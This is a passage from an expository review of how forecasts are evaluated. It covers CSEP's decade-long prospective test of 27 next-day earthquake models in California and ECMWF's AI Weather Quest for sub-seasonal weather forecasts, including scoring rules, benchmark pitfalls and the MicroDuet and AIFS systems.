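Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, know of no meaningful competition that has used such a lottery. They propose instead to reduce the role of luck by comparing each forecast with whichever combination of the other participants' forecasts turned out to be most accurate. If an event with a true probability of 5% happens, a good forecaster who said 6% scores badly against the outcome but well against a combined forecast of 4%. In tests on data from real forecasting contests, this method predicted forecasters' later performance better than the usual ranking did. However, Srinivasan and colleagues have not proved that it makes forecasters honest, and it requires enough good forecasters to combine. Organisers who only want to measure ability can more simply publish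 each participant's skill score with its margin of error and offer no prize for first place.

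## Eleven years of next-day earthquake forecasts in California

Seismologists cannot predict the day of a large earthquake, but after one strikes they can estimate how many more will follow and where. Every midnight from August 2007 to August 2018, a testing centre in California issued such estimates for the next 24 hours. The test was part of the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international group of researchers who agree on the region, data and test procedures in advance. Bayona, Serafini and colleagues (2026) evaluated all 51,625 forecasts, which came from 27 models, in *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California*. The evaluation period included 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more. All 27 models are statistical systems that forecast only earthquakes.

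### Handing over the code

Nine research groups from Italy, California, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and Japan supplied their models as computer code. Staff at the testing centre, not the developers, installed each model on one machine, ran it for weeks or months on a second to check that it was stable, and then moved it to a third, which issued the forecasts automatically (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2025, *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts*).

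Each forecast started at midnight UTC and used only earthquakes recorded before then. The forecasts divided California and its surroundings into 7,682 cells, each roughly 10 km across, and earthquake magnitudes into 51 ranges. For each of the 391,782 combinations of cell and magnitude range, each model gave the expected number of earthquakes in the next 24 hours, usually a tiny fraction. The developers had fitted their models' parameters to past earthquakes. Most models kept the same parameters throughout, so only the list of recent earthquakes they used changed from day to day.

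This makes the test almost strictly prospective, with small flaws. When the earthquake catalogue or a model's code failed, staff re-ran the forecast by hand, possibly after the day it covered, but with the same code and data cut-off. Most models are missing forecasts for some days. A later check found two different forecasts for the same date in five cases. The checkers kept the one that agreed better with the days around it, or the newer one if that didn't decide it.

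Because the code was frozen, its errors also went uncorrected. One model, KJ-SMOOTHING-V1, produced a long-term earthquake rate about 4,600 times the one its developers had published. Bayona and colleagues recommend reviewing its code.

### Background and aftershocks

Most of the best-known models in the test belong to a family called ETAS, for "epidemic-type aftershock sequence". An ETAS model computes the rate of earthquakes at time t and place x as

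rate(t, x) = μ + sum over all earlier earthquakes i of g(t − tᵢ, rᵢ, mᵢ)

Here μ is the background rate, which in many versions varies from place to place. The function g is the extra rate due to an earlier earthquake of magnitude mᵢ, at time tᵢ and distance rᵢ. It grows exponentially with magnitude, shrinks with distance, and fades with time roughly as 1/(t − tᵢ + c), where c is a short delay. The fading follows a version of a law that the seismologist Fusakichi Omori proposed in 1894. Under it, the rate of aftershocks ten days after an earthquake is about a tenth of the rate after one day. Because the sum includes aftershocks, each aftershock can trigger more of its own, as in an epidemic. For magnitudes, most versions use the Gutenberg–Richter law, under which earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude.

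The main alternative, STEP (Short-Term Earthquake Probability), also has a background part and an aftershock part, but it takes the larger of the two instead of adding them. As data come in, it re-estimates how productive each aftershock sequence is. Agencies in Italy, New Zealand and the United States base public forecasts on models of these two types. The test also included weighted averages of several models, and models that smooth past earthquakes without a fixed formula.

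### How many earthquakes

The simplest check compares the total number of earthquakes that a model forecast with the number that occurred. One of the two oldest ETAS versions forecast 678 earthquakes over its 11 years, and 579 occurred. Whether that is a failure depends on how much the total could vary by chance. CSEP's original number test assumes a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of n earthquakes is

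P(n) = λⁿ e^(−λ) / n!

where λ is the expected number. The standard deviation is then √λ, or about 26 for this model, so 95% of outcomes should lie between about 627 and 729. The ETAS version fails. Of the 21 models that forecast earthquakes from magnitude 3.95 upwards, only two passed. One of them was an updated STEP, which forecast 254 earthquakes where 246 occurred. The other six models in the test covered only magnitudes from 4.95 upwards.

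A Poisson distribution describes events that happen independently, but earthquakes trigger one another. A single large earthquake can add dozens to the total, so real totals vary by much more than √λ. Bayona and colleagues repeated the test with a negative binomial distribution, which allows the underlying rate to vary. Its variance is λ + αλ² instead of λ, where λ is the mean and α measures the extra variation. They estimated the variance from California's historical record. 20 of the 21 models passed this test with the same forecasts and earthquakes.

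The wider distribution is more realistic, and seismologists had used it in such tests since 2010, so it was not introduced to help these models pass. It also makes the test much easier to pass. One model overestimated the long-term rate by about 44% and still passed. Bayona and colleagues report that about 95% of the models were consistent with the number of earthquakes. This means that the totals did not clearly contradict those models' forecasts, but the forecasts may still have been inaccurate.

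The Poisson assumption does less harm when examiners use it only to compare models. The usual score is x − y ln x for a forecast of x earthquakes and an outcome of y. In *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts*, Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues (2026) point out that this score is proper for forecasts of an expected number, whatever the distribution, because if the true mean is m, the expected score is x − m ln x, which is lowest at x = m. The choice among proper scores can still change the ranking. Among five models for Italy, one ETAS version came first under the squared error, while a weighted average of three models came first under the Poisson score.

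### Where and how large

The location test checks the calibration of the model's maps. For each day with at least one earthquake, the examiners simulate 10,000 sets of earthquakes from the model's map, each with the same number of active cells as that day really had. They then calculate the share of simulated sets that fit the map worse than the real earthquakes did. If the map is right, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the shares for many days should be spread evenly.

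Fifteen of the 21 models passed, while the others either concentrated their forecasts too much or spread them too widely. In the first week after the magnitude 7.2 El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake of April 2010, STEP's share was 0.00 because it had concentrated its forecast on a few cells and many earthquakes fell outside them. The older ETAS version had a share of 0.99 because it had spread its forecast over too wide an area. A later version, which differs only in how narrowly it smooths past earthquakes, forecast significantly better from 2013 to 2016. Running many related models side by side allows comparisons like this, which isolate the effect of a single design choice.

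All the models passed CSEP's magnitude test, and all but the updated STEP passed a second, more sensitive one. Passing is weak evidence of skill, because nearly all the models base their magnitudes on some form of the Gutenberg–Richter law. The updated STEP had forecast more earthquakes between magnitudes 6 and 7 than that law implies, and none of magnitude 6 or more occurred in its region.

### Information gain

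Consistency tests can't show whether daily updates improve forecasts, because a fixed map of earthquake rates might pass them too. Bayona and colleagues therefore also compared each model with a baseline whose rates never change. The baseline's developers made it by smoothing the locations of small past earthquakes, and for 15 years it has done better than other fixed maps of California. It serves the same purpose as climatology in weather forecasting. Because it has a separate rate for each cell, a model gets no credit just for forecasting higher rates near active faults. This avoids the pooling problem that Hamill and Juras described for rain forecasts.

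Information gain measures how much a forecast's logarithmic score exceeds a baseline's. If a forecast gives a cell the rate λ, the Poisson probability of no earthquake there is e^(−λ), so the forecast scores ln(1 − e^(−λ)) if the cell has at least one earthquake and −λ if it has none. Examiners add up these scores over all cells and days, subtract the baseline's total, and divide by the number of active cells. Before scoring, they rescale both forecasts to match the number of places where earthquakes occurred, so a forecast gets no credit for predicting that number correctly.

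Suppose one cell is active on each of two days, so both forecasts' rates add up to 1 each day. On Monday, an aftershock occurs in a cell where the model's rate was 0.6 and the baseline's was 0.01. The active cell contributes ln(0.451 / 0.00995) ≈ 3.81. The quiet cells contribute 0.99 − 0.4 = 0.59, because the model had put less of its total rate in them. The gain is 4.40. On Tuesday, an earthquake occurs far from any recent activity, where the model's rate was 0.002 and the baseline's was 0.01. The gain is −1.61. The average gain is about 1.40, and since e^1.40 ≈ 4, the model gave the observed pattern about four times the baseline's probability per active cell.

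The best gains in the real test varied widely:

| Period | Earthquakes | Active cells | Highest gain | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2007 – Jan 2009 | 69 | 47 | 1.25 | STEP |
| Jan 2009 – Sep 2010 | 214 | 89 | 5.85 | STEP and ETAS |
| Sep 2010 – Jul 2012 | 81 | 58 | 2.12 | Updated STEP (smaller region) |
| Jul 2012 – Oct 2012 | 27 | 15 | 0.81 | STEP |
| Jan 2013 – Jul 2016 | 131 | 81 | 4.16 | ETAS averaged with a smoothing model |
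| Oct 2016 – Aug 2018 | 38 | 33 | 1.91 | ETAS with a changing background |

The gain of 5.85, a factor of about 350, comes from the period of the El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake, when most of the activity was aftershocks in a small area, which a fixed map cannot forecast. The gain of 0.81 in 2012 was not statistically significant, and one model did far worse than the baseline in those months, at −3.96. A test lasting only a year or two would mostly have measured whether a large earthquake happened to occur. New models also joined and old ones stopped, so the rows in the table do not show a single model getting better or worse.

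The forecasts were fixed in advance, but this scoring method was not. *Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California* (Bayona, Savran and colleagues, 2022) introduced the yes-or-no score per cell because a few clusters could dominate the result under the older Poisson score. In one cell where three earthquakes struck on the same day in 2016, the baseline scored about −20 under the old method and −6 under the new one. This reason is sound and came from a different set of forecasts. Still, examiners who choose a score after the outcomes are known have a freedom that the forecasters did not.

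### The days when the large earthquakes struck

Every model running at the time underestimated the number of earthquakes on the day of the magnitude 6.5 Ferndale earthquake in January 2010. The same happened on the day of the El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake, on the first day of a swarm near Brawley in August 2012, and on the day of a magnitude 6.8 earthquake off Mendocino in March 2014. A forecast issued at midnight cannot include the aftershocks of an earthquake that strikes at noon. Italy's public system reduces this problem by issuing a new forecast after every earthquake of magnitude 3.5 or more.

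These misses are weaker evidence against the models than they seem. Bayona and colleagues picked the days because large earthquakes occurred on them, and Lerch and colleagues showed that even a perfect forecaster's estimates look too low on days picked that way. The misses still matter to the public because they confirm that the models give no useful warning of the first large shock unless activity is already high.

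The days after these earthquakes are a fairer test. In the two weeks after the Ferndale, Brawley and Mendocino events, more than 80% of the models were consistent with the daily counts. After El Mayor–Cucapah, the forecasts stayed too low for two more days. Even STEP, which adjusts to each sequence, was too low, so this sequence probably produced more aftershocks than usual. By contrast, the magnitude 6.0 South Napa earthquake in August 2014 had no aftershocks of magnitude 3.95 or more.

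The Brawley swarm had no single main shock, and one study has attributed it to fluid injection at a geothermal field. Its nine earthquakes above the threshold all came on the first day. The models treated it as an ordinary sequence and correctly forecast a decline. But with so few earthquakes after the first day, a forecast interval of zero to one a day was very likely to be correct anyway. The fixed baseline did about as well as most of the daily models in those months, as measured by information gain.

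### Long-term forecasts that looked better in hindsight

The 2022 work by Bayona and colleagues is mainly about long-term forecasts, which are maps of earthquake rates that stay the same for years. In 2014 a team that included two of the same researchers had tried to improve on the fixed baseline by multiplying its rate in each cell by a factor that depended on a second map. They tuned the factors to earthquakes from 2006 to 2010, 31 in all of California and 22 in the south. On those same earthquakes the combined maps beat the baseline, even after a penalty for the number of tuned parameters. On the earthquakes of 2011 to 2020, the gains became losses:

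| Second map | Gain per earthquake, 2006–2010 | Gain per earthquake, 2011–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Plate motions and faults | about 0.25 | −0.42 |
| Recent fluctuations in activity | about 0.25 | −0.71 |
| Ground strain (southern California) | about 0.5 | −0.68 |

None of the 16 combined maps or the five older maps tested alongside them was significantly better than the baseline. The likely cause is overfitting, since 22 or 31 earthquakes are very few for tuning a map. The factor lowered the rate below the baseline's where the second map showed little activity, and some of the later earthquakes struck in those places.

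The decade was also unusual in having only 40 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more, compared with 83 in the 1990s. No large earthquake occurred on a major known fault, and one that did might have favoured maps based on faults and strain. A similar combined map for the whole world, tuned on 1,085 earthquakes, continued to outperform its two component maps on 651 later ones. The failure in California may therefore be due more to the small sample than to a flaw in combining maps.

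Bayona and colleagues call the test prospective, which is not quite true for the combined maps because they date from 2014 and eight of the 40 earthquakes happened before then. The maps failed even though any knowledge of those eight earthquakes could only have improved their results.

### Neural networks against ETAS

ETAS has about ten adjustable numbers, while earthquake catalogues now contain hundreds of thousands of events. Machine-learning researchers have therefore built neural point processes, in which a neural network learns from the catalogue how past earthquakes change the rate of future ones. Their developers reported good results, but Stockman, Lawson and Werner (2024), in *EarthquakeNPP*, found serious faults in the benchmark most of them used. The benchmark divided Japan's earthquake record into short segments and assigned them alternately to training and testing, so a model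 could learn from the aftershocks of the earthquakes it was tested on. It also left out the months around the magnitude 9.0 Tōhoku earthquake of 2011 and did not include a full version of ETAS for comparison.

Stockman and colleagues built a benchmark from Californian catalogues in which all the training data predate the test data. None of the five neural models they tried outperformed ETAS. Some came close on the timing of earthquakes, but ETAS was better on location in every dataset. Only two of the five could simulate whole days of earthquakes fast enough for CSEP's tests. A perfectly calibrated model would pass the number test on about 95% of days. On the standard catalogue for California, ETAS passed on 95.8% of days and the two neural models on about 86% and 87%.

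These results apply to particular network designs. None of the five networks received the magnitudes of past earthquakes, and some could use only the last 20 events, while ETAS uses the magnitude of every earthquake in the record. The networks did worst after large earthquakes, when that information matters most. In quiet periods they forecast the timing of earthquakes better than ETAS, which assumed a constant background rate.

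Zhu (2026), in *Earthquake Aftershock Forecasting using Conditional Generative Models*, reports better results with a different design called QuakeGen, a diffusion model like those behind many image generators. It starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a map of future earthquakes remains. Its input is a set of maps of recent earthquakes and their magnitudes, including the first 1.6 hours of aftershocks. Zhu trained it on 2,046 sequences from 1990 to 2023 and tested it on 80 from 2024 and 2025, against the model behind the US Geological Survey's public aftershock forecasts. Measured against a uniform map, QuakeGen's median information gain on location was 3.65 per earthquake for the first three hours, compared with 2.23 for the Survey's model. Over 30 days, the gains were 1.64 and 0.99. Aftershocks tend to line up along the broken fault, and QuakeGen reproduced these shapes,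 while the Survey's model produced a broad circular halo. In two parts of southern California, a single QuakeGen model also did slightly better than ETAS models tuned to each area, with a median gain of 1.66 against 1.49 for one-day forecasts.

The 80 recent sequences had all happened before the paper appeared, so the test was a backtest on held-out years, although the paper calls them "a strictly prospective test set". A developer can adjust a model's design after seeing its results on such data. Zhu also discarded sequences with fewer than 100 aftershocks. A network trained only on productive sequences will tend to forecast productive ones, while the Survey's model relies on averages for each type of region. This selection may partly explain why the Survey's model forecast, in the median case, only 63% of the number of aftershocks observed over 30 days. It is less likely to explain QuakeGen's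 advantage in forecasting location.

### A few busy weeks in Central Asia

*Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (Alim, 2026) shows how easily a small dataset can make one model look better than another when it isn't. The paper re-examines the author's own neural network, which forecasts weekly numbers of earthquakes in 17 large cells over the Tian Shan and Pamir mountains. An earlier version of the paper reported that the network beat a simpler statistical model. When Alim gave the simpler model a separate average for each cell, the network's remaining advantage was 3.4% and not significant. All of that advantage came from a single week in one cell, out of 4,420 combinations of week and cell, and the network did slightly worse than the simpler model when that week was left out for that cell.

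The Poisson assumption fit the data poorly here too. The test period had six cases of three or more earthquakes in one cell in one week. An ETAS model with a Poisson distribution forecast 0.72 such cases. The same model forecast 4.45 with a negative binomial distribution, which has one extra parameter for the spread.

Alim then froze the code, wrote down what he expected, and downloaded the earthquakes from January 2024 to mid-September 2026 for what he calls a blind test. This too was a backtest, because the earthquakes had already happened, but it was stricter than usual. The result for the Poisson assumption held up, with seven busy cases against a forecast of 0.39. He reports that three of his other expectations failed. The most instructive failure followed a magnitude 7.0 earthquake in January 2024, which produced 45 earthquakes in one cell in a week, when the highest weekly count in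 the training data was 22. Given inputs outside the range of the training data, one of the simpler models forecast as many as 9,957 earthquakes in a week. The neural network never forecast more than 2.1, and ETAS forecast 0.076 for the following week, when eight occurred. The network was off by much less than the simpler model, but it did not predict the aftershocks either.

### When the catalogue changes

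Agencies revise their estimates of an earthquake's magnitude when they reanalyse the recordings or recalibrate their instruments, so the outcome of a forecast can change after the event. Bayona and colleagues last accessed the catalogue for their 2026 evaluation in June of that year, nearly eight years after the final forecast.

Small revisions to magnitudes matter because so many earthquakes lie close to the threshold. Under the Gutenberg–Richter law, about 21% of earthquakes above magnitude 3.95 are below 4.05, so if an agency lowered every magnitude by 0.1, about a fifth of the 597 earthquakes would drop out of the test. The older ETAS version forecast 678 earthquakes and failed the Poisson test with 579. If all magnitudes had been 0.05 higher, about 650 earthquakes would have counted and the model would have passed. Random corrections to individual earthquakes largely cancel out, but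 a change of method shifts all magnitudes in the same direction. Researchers partly attribute an ETAS model's excessive forecasts after New Zealand's 2016 Kaikōura earthquake to differences in magnitude calibration.

Catalogues also miss earthquakes. In the hours after a large shock, its vibrations hide many small aftershocks, when counting them matters most for a forecast. A change in which earthquakes a catalogue includes can also look like a change in earthquake activity. Stockman and colleagues note that from 2009 the US Geological Survey's global data for Japan include only earthquakes above magnitude 4, although the earlier benchmark treated the data as complete down to 2.5. In Alim's study, the apparent shortfall of the Poisson ETAS forecasts fell from a factor of 8.3 to 2.8 when earthquakes too small for the catalogue to record reliably were included.

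Backtests have an advantage because they usually give their models the corrected catalogue, while the CSEP models could use only the catalogue as it stood at midnight. Some of the catalogues in EarthquakeNPP, including the one Zhu used for southern California, come from later searches of old recordings for signals that resemble known earthquakes. A forecaster at the time would not have had these extra events. Some may have been found only because a later earthquake supplied the pattern for the search, in which case the input would contain a little information from the future.

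Before the test begins, examiners can limit these problems by naming the catalogue and the date of the version they will use. They can also store the data each model received, as CSEP's testing centre did, and score the forecasts against both the first and the revised magnitudes to see whether the ranking changes.

### Eight years to a full evaluation

The last forecast was for 30 August 2018, and its outcome was known, at least provisionally, a day later. The cleaned database of forecasts appeared in August 2025 and the full evaluation in August 2026. None of that delay came from waiting for earthquakes. In the meantime, CSEP's researchers wrote new software for such tests, released in 2022, and checked the forecasts for gaps and duplicates.

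The delay had drawbacks. The test ended ten months before the magnitude 7.1 Ridgecrest earthquake of July 2019, which would have been valuable to include. Agencies kept issuing public forecasts from related models without the full results, and Italy's system still uses parameters last updated in April 2009. All five neural models in EarthquakeNPP date from 2021 or later, so the test could not include them.

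AI models can still be run on the same days, since the forecasts and scoring code are now public, but this would be a backtest. Serafini and colleagues warn that anyone who uses the database this way must train only on earthquakes from before 2008. Bayona and colleagues recommend prospective comparisons between the statistical models and neural point processes. Researchers can now run such tests themselves with CSEP's software, without a central testing centre.

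## The AI Weather Quest: global weather three and four weeks ahead

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run a live competition called the AI Weather Quest since August 2025. ECMWF is an intergovernmental organisation whose global weather model is the usual standard of comparison. Teams forecast temperature, air pressure and rainfall across the globe, three and four weeks ahead. Their models are specialised systems that learn from weather data, often in combination with conventional forecasts.

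*The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2025) describes a weekly routine in which each round starts on a Thursday and teams have until Sunday to submit forecasts for two later weeks, days 19 to 25 and days 26 to 32. The scores appear on day 37. The first year had four periods of 13 rounds each, and each team could enter up to three models. The competition started with 28 teams, and more than 45 had taken part by the end of the year. Unlike the developers in the Californian earthquake test, the teams run their own models and submit only the probabilities.

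The forecasts cover a grid with a spacing of 1.5 degrees, or about 29,000 points. At each point, a forecaster assigns probabilities to five ranges, from the lowest fifth of past values for that time of year to the highest. The boundaries come from 100 past values, five from around the same date in each of 20 years. Climatology, the baseline, therefore gives each range 20%, so a forecaster can't earn a positive score just by knowing that Norway is wetter than Spain.

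### Why this lead time is hard

Three or four weeks into a forecast, the starting measurements of the weather no longer help much. The slower influence of the ocean and land surface, which helps with seasonal forecasts, is still weak. Researchers call this range a "predictability desert".

Much of the remaining predictability comes from a few large patterns, as Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues (2026) explain in *AIFS-SUBS*. One is the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a region of heavy tropical rain that travels east around the globe over one to two months. Another is a sudden stratospheric warming, in which the winds high above the pole break down and cold weather often follows in northern Europe over the next few weeks. Such events happen only a few times a year, so a model can be skilful in some weeks and no better than climatology in most others.

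Most forecasting centres use dynamical models, which compute the future state of the atmosphere from physical equations, one short step at a time. Small errors in each step add up, and after three weeks the model may be much too warm or too wet in some regions. To get probabilities, the centres run the model many times from slightly different starting conditions and count how many runs fall in each range. In an example from ECMWF's *Submitting Forecasts*, 85 of 100 runs fall in the fourth range and 15 in the top one, which gives probabilities of 85% and 15%.

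Before the competition began, Talib and colleagues scored six centres' dynamical models on forecasts from July 2024 to June 2025. Only the models from ECMWF and the Canadian weather service consistently beat climatology.

### Scoring five ranges

The ranked probability score (RPS) compares cumulative probabilities. Let F_k be the forecast probability that the outcome falls in range k or a lower one, and let O_k be 1 if it did and 0 if not. Then

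RPS = sum over k of (F_k − O_k)²

This adds up the Brier scores for the four boundaries between the ranges, and the fifth term is always zero. Suppose that a forecaster gives the five ranges at one grid point probabilities of 0.10, 0.10, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.35, and the outcome falls in the top range:

| Range | Forecast, cumulative | Climatology, cumulative | Outcome, cumulative | Forecast's penalty | Climatology's penalty |
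|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.04 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.0400 | 0.16 |
| Middle | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.1600 | 0.36 |
| Fourth | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.4225 | 0.64 |
| Top | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 0.6325 | 1.20 |

The ranked probability skill score (RPSS) is 1 − 0.6325 / 1.20, or about 0.47. Using cumulative probabilities gives near misses a smaller penalty than bad ones. Putting 100% on the fourth range would have scored 1 here, and putting 100% on the lowest range would have scored 4.

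A skill of 0.47 at one point is mostly luck. The same forecast would have had a skill of −0.61 if the outcome had fallen in the lowest range. Even if its probabilities were exactly right, its average penalty would be 0.7175, compared with 0.83 for climatology, giving a skill of only 0.14. Most forecasts three weeks ahead should be closer to 20% per range than this one, so global skill scores of 0.05 or 0.10 are respectable.

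On such a small scale, minor effects such as the number of runs matter. If a model with no information about the coming weather makes M runs, the probabilities counted from them scatter around 20% by chance, and its expected skill is −1/M, or −0.02 with 50 runs. The competition doesn't correct for this effect, but when Talib and colleagues did, the Korean and Japanese models also beat climatology on temperature and pressure.

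Another is global warming, because the baseline comes from the previous 20 years. Suppose temperatures at some place are now a quarter of a standard deviation higher than in those years. The true probabilities are then about 14%, 17%, 19%, 22% and 28%, and a forecaster who stated them every week would have a skill of about 0.035. The effect should matter less when two good models are compared, since both can account for the trend.

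### One score for the globe

The competition combines all places and weeks into one score for each variable and lead time:

RPSS = 1 − (sum of w × RPS of the forecast) / (sum of w × RPS of climatology)

The weight w is the cosine of the latitude, because grid points lie closer together towards the poles. The row at 60° north has as many points as the row at the equator but is half as long, so each of its points gets half the weight.

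The order of the calculation also matters. At a single point, climatology's penalty is 1.20 if the outcome falls in the lowest or highest range, 0.60 in the second or fourth, and 0.40 in the middle. If examiners calculated a skill score at each point by dividing by these numbers and then averaged the scores, an error would count three times as much when the outcome was in the middle range as when it was extreme. A forecaster who knew nothing could then get an average skill of about 0.04 by always stating 11%, 22%, 33%, 22% and 11%. Giving tornadoes extra weight because they happened has the same fault, since the weight depends on the outcome. If examiners add up the penalties before taking the ratio, the same forecast scores about −0.03. ECMWF's *Evaluation System* uses this second method for the final ranking of each period, adding up the penalties from all 13 weeks instead of averaging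 the weekly skill scores.

The Quest scores pressure forecasts everywhere, but temperature and rainfall forecasts only over land. The rainfall score also leaves out deserts where at least four-fifths of past weeks had no rain. The overall ranking is based on the average of the skill scores for the three variables.

### Results from the first year

The results of the first two periods are the best documented. The participation figures come from Loegel, Talib and colleagues (2026), in *AI Weather Quest at mid-year*, and the scores from Talib, Loegel and colleagues (2026), in a second article called *The AI Weather Quest*:

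| | Autumn 2025 | Winter 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 35 | 37 |
| Models | 60 | 66 |
| Models above climatology at both lead times | 5 | 7 |
| First place at both lead times | MicroDuet | MicroDuet |

The third row counts only each team's best model, and only models that forecast all three variables in every round. The two articles disagree about how many models qualified. Loegel and colleagues give 13 for autumn and 18 for winter, or 31 in total, while Talib and colleagues give 39 for the two periods together. By either count, most of the qualifying models did not beat climatology.

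MicroDuet comes from MicroEnsemble, a team that includes researchers from Microsoft, Harvard, MIT and the University of Toronto. In autumn it came first for every variable at both lead times. ECMWF's *SON Awards presentation* (2025) puts CMAandFDU, a team from the China Meteorological Administration and Fudan University, second. In winter the closest rivals were LP, from the Jiangsu Climate Center in China, and ECMWF's own team, AIFS. According to an ECMWF announcement (2026), LP's method for rainfall took fewer than 100 extra lines of code and runs in under ten seconds on an ordinary computer.

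Talib and colleagues also compared the best model of each type with ECMWF's dynamical model, week by week over both periods. MicroDuet was significantly better for all three variables at both lead times. The best purely data-driven model, which uses no dynamical forecasts, was significantly better almost only for rainfall, the variable dynamical models forecast least well. Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, who built MicroDuet, report in *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026) that in autumn all six centres' models did worse than climatology on rainfall, even after the usual corrections. An average of the six did better than climatology, but MicroDuet's skill, at 0.06 to 0.07, was two to three times as high.

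It is less clear whether MicroDuet stayed ahead in the second half of the year. ECMWF's *Awards Webinars* names CMAandFDU, SBUHybrid and IgnisNeuralis42 as the "top scorers" who presented their work after the spring period, but doesn't give their places. MicroEnsemble's absence from the list doesn't prove that it lost its lead, since the competition's advisory board had warned in January that the awards could become repetitive if the same teams kept presenting. ECMWF's *Register for the AI Weather Quest* also gave no places when it announced talks by CMAandFDU, MicroEnsemble and a European team called CLINT for the annual awards on 24 September 2026, where the latest rankings were to be presented.

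The number of models that scored above climatology rose during the year. In March, Talib and colleagues interpreted the rise from five to seven, and better scores among lower-ranked teams, as a sign that teams were improving their models. ECMWF's later *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026) instead attributes much of the growth to new entrants. Among models that had taken part in at least 80% of the weeks, the number with positive skill stayed fairly stable. The weather was also easier to forecast at some times than at others. Scores were especially high during recent heatwaves outside the tropics and during the current phase of the El Niño cycle, a slow swing in Pacific Ocean temperatures that affects weather around the world.

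### How MicroDuet works

MicroDuet takes ECMWF's dynamical forecast and corrects its systematic errors. ECMWF regularly runs its current model on starting dates from the past 20 years. Guan and colleagues compare these forecasts with what happened and compute two corrections, separately for each place and each boundary between ranges.

The first removes the average past error for that time of year:

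corrected F_k = F_k + average past value of (O_k − F_k)

Suppose the model's late-November forecasts have given the driest range at some place an average probability of 30%, but only 20% of those weeks were that dry. If a new forecast gives 35%, the correction lowers it to 25%. The averaging period extends 14, 28 or 35 days on either side of the date, whichever worked best over the previous three years.

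The second correction is a linear regression:

corrected F_k = a + b × climatology + c × latest observed week + d × an earlier week + e × F_k

The coefficients a to e come from past data. If the model's forecasts for a place have been useless, e will be close to zero and the corrected forecast will rely on climatology and recent weather. The method then averages the two corrected forecasts.

MicroDuet applies this procedure to both the dynamical forecast and the output of PoET, a neural network with about 27 million parameters that adjusts the individual runs of that forecast. It uses the corrected dynamical forecast for rainfall, the corrected PoET forecast for pressure, and an equal blend of the two for temperature. The team chose this mix before the competition began, based on results for 2024.

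ECMWF already corrects its forecasts more simply, by taking the boundaries between ranges from the model's own past runs, so a model that is always too wet no longer forecasts a wet week every week. In a backtest on 2016 to 2024, using only the dynamical forecast as input, Guan and colleagues' method raised the skill of these corrected forecasts by 26–37% for temperature and 16–32% for pressure. For rainfall, skill rose from near zero to consistently positive. The linear regression alone was significantly better than ECMWF's correction in five of the six combinations of variable and lead time, so much of the improvement came from simple statistics rather than a large neural network.

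Guan and colleagues also cite a November 2025 forecast in which MicroDuet predicted a mid-December cold spell in the eastern United States that ECMWF's corrected model missed. The press reported the forecast before the cold arrived, so it was a real prediction. But the skill scores are much better evidence than a single success because they cover every week.

### Learned and physical knowledge

MicroDuet's lead is evidence that machine learning can improve a dynamical model, but not that it can replace one. The information about the coming weeks comes mainly from the dynamical model's physical equations, and MicroDuet has mostly learned where and when that model tends to be wrong.

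AIFS, short for Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System, is a better test of whether learning can replace the equations. The version that Schloer and colleagues describe has about 230 million parameters. It computes the next day's weather from the current day and the day before:

x(t + 1 day) = x(t) + f(x(t), x(t − 1 day), noise)

where x is the state of the atmosphere and f is a neural network. It repeats this step until it reaches the target week. The random noise makes each run different, and the team's competition entry used 200 runs. An earlier AIFS for shorter forecasts moves ahead six hours at a time, but one-day steps leave fewer occasions for errors to build up.

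Over 29 live weeks from August 2025 to February 2026, this entry's average skill was slightly, but not significantly, higher than ECMWF's dynamical model's. The dynamical model was ahead on temperature, the two were about equal on pressure, and AIFS was significantly better on rainfall three weeks ahead. A network trained on past weather, with no equations of motion built in, therefore roughly matched one of the best physical models at this range. An AIFS run also uses about 200 times less energy, although part of the saving comes from a coarser grid and far fewer vertical levels.

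Part of MicroDuet's lead over AIFS may come from Guan and colleagues' correction rather than the underlying dynamical forecast. When they applied the correction to AIFS forecasts for 2025, average skill rose from 0.03 to about 0.06. MicroDuet's higher score therefore doesn't show that physics-based models forecast better than machine-learning models. A fair comparison would apply the same correction to both systems over the same weeks, but their main results for the two cover different years.

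Schloer and colleagues' work also shows why live tests and tests on past data complement each other. They held out the years 2007 to 2011 for a backtest but trained on the years before and after. They acknowledge that the model could have drawn on information about the climate from both sides of that gap, and call the live competition "a genuine out-of-sample future test". However, ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) notes that a single year is too short to judge skill that depends on a few rare events. The backtest is less clean but covers five years. ECMWF has since started running AIFS-SUBS, a closely related version, in real time as an experiment.

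### Outcomes from a reanalysis

The outcomes come from ERA5, a reanalysis, or reconstruction of past weather on a regular grid. ERA5 combines observations from satellites, balloons, ships and ground stations with short forecasts from a 2016 version of ECMWF's dynamical model. Where there are few instruments, the model fills the gaps. The competition uses ERA5T, the first release, which is available within days.

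A reanalysis gives an outcome for every grid point, even in the middle of the Pacific, and heating one thermometer with a hair dryer would hardly affect it. But it shares some of the errors of the weather model used to produce it. Talib and colleagues acknowledge that ERA5T may favour forecasting systems that resemble ECMWF's, which may explain part of the gap between ECMWF and the other centres. MicroDuet could benefit in two ways, because it starts from ECMWF's forecasts and is trained to correct them towards ERA5. AIFS was also trained on ERA5.

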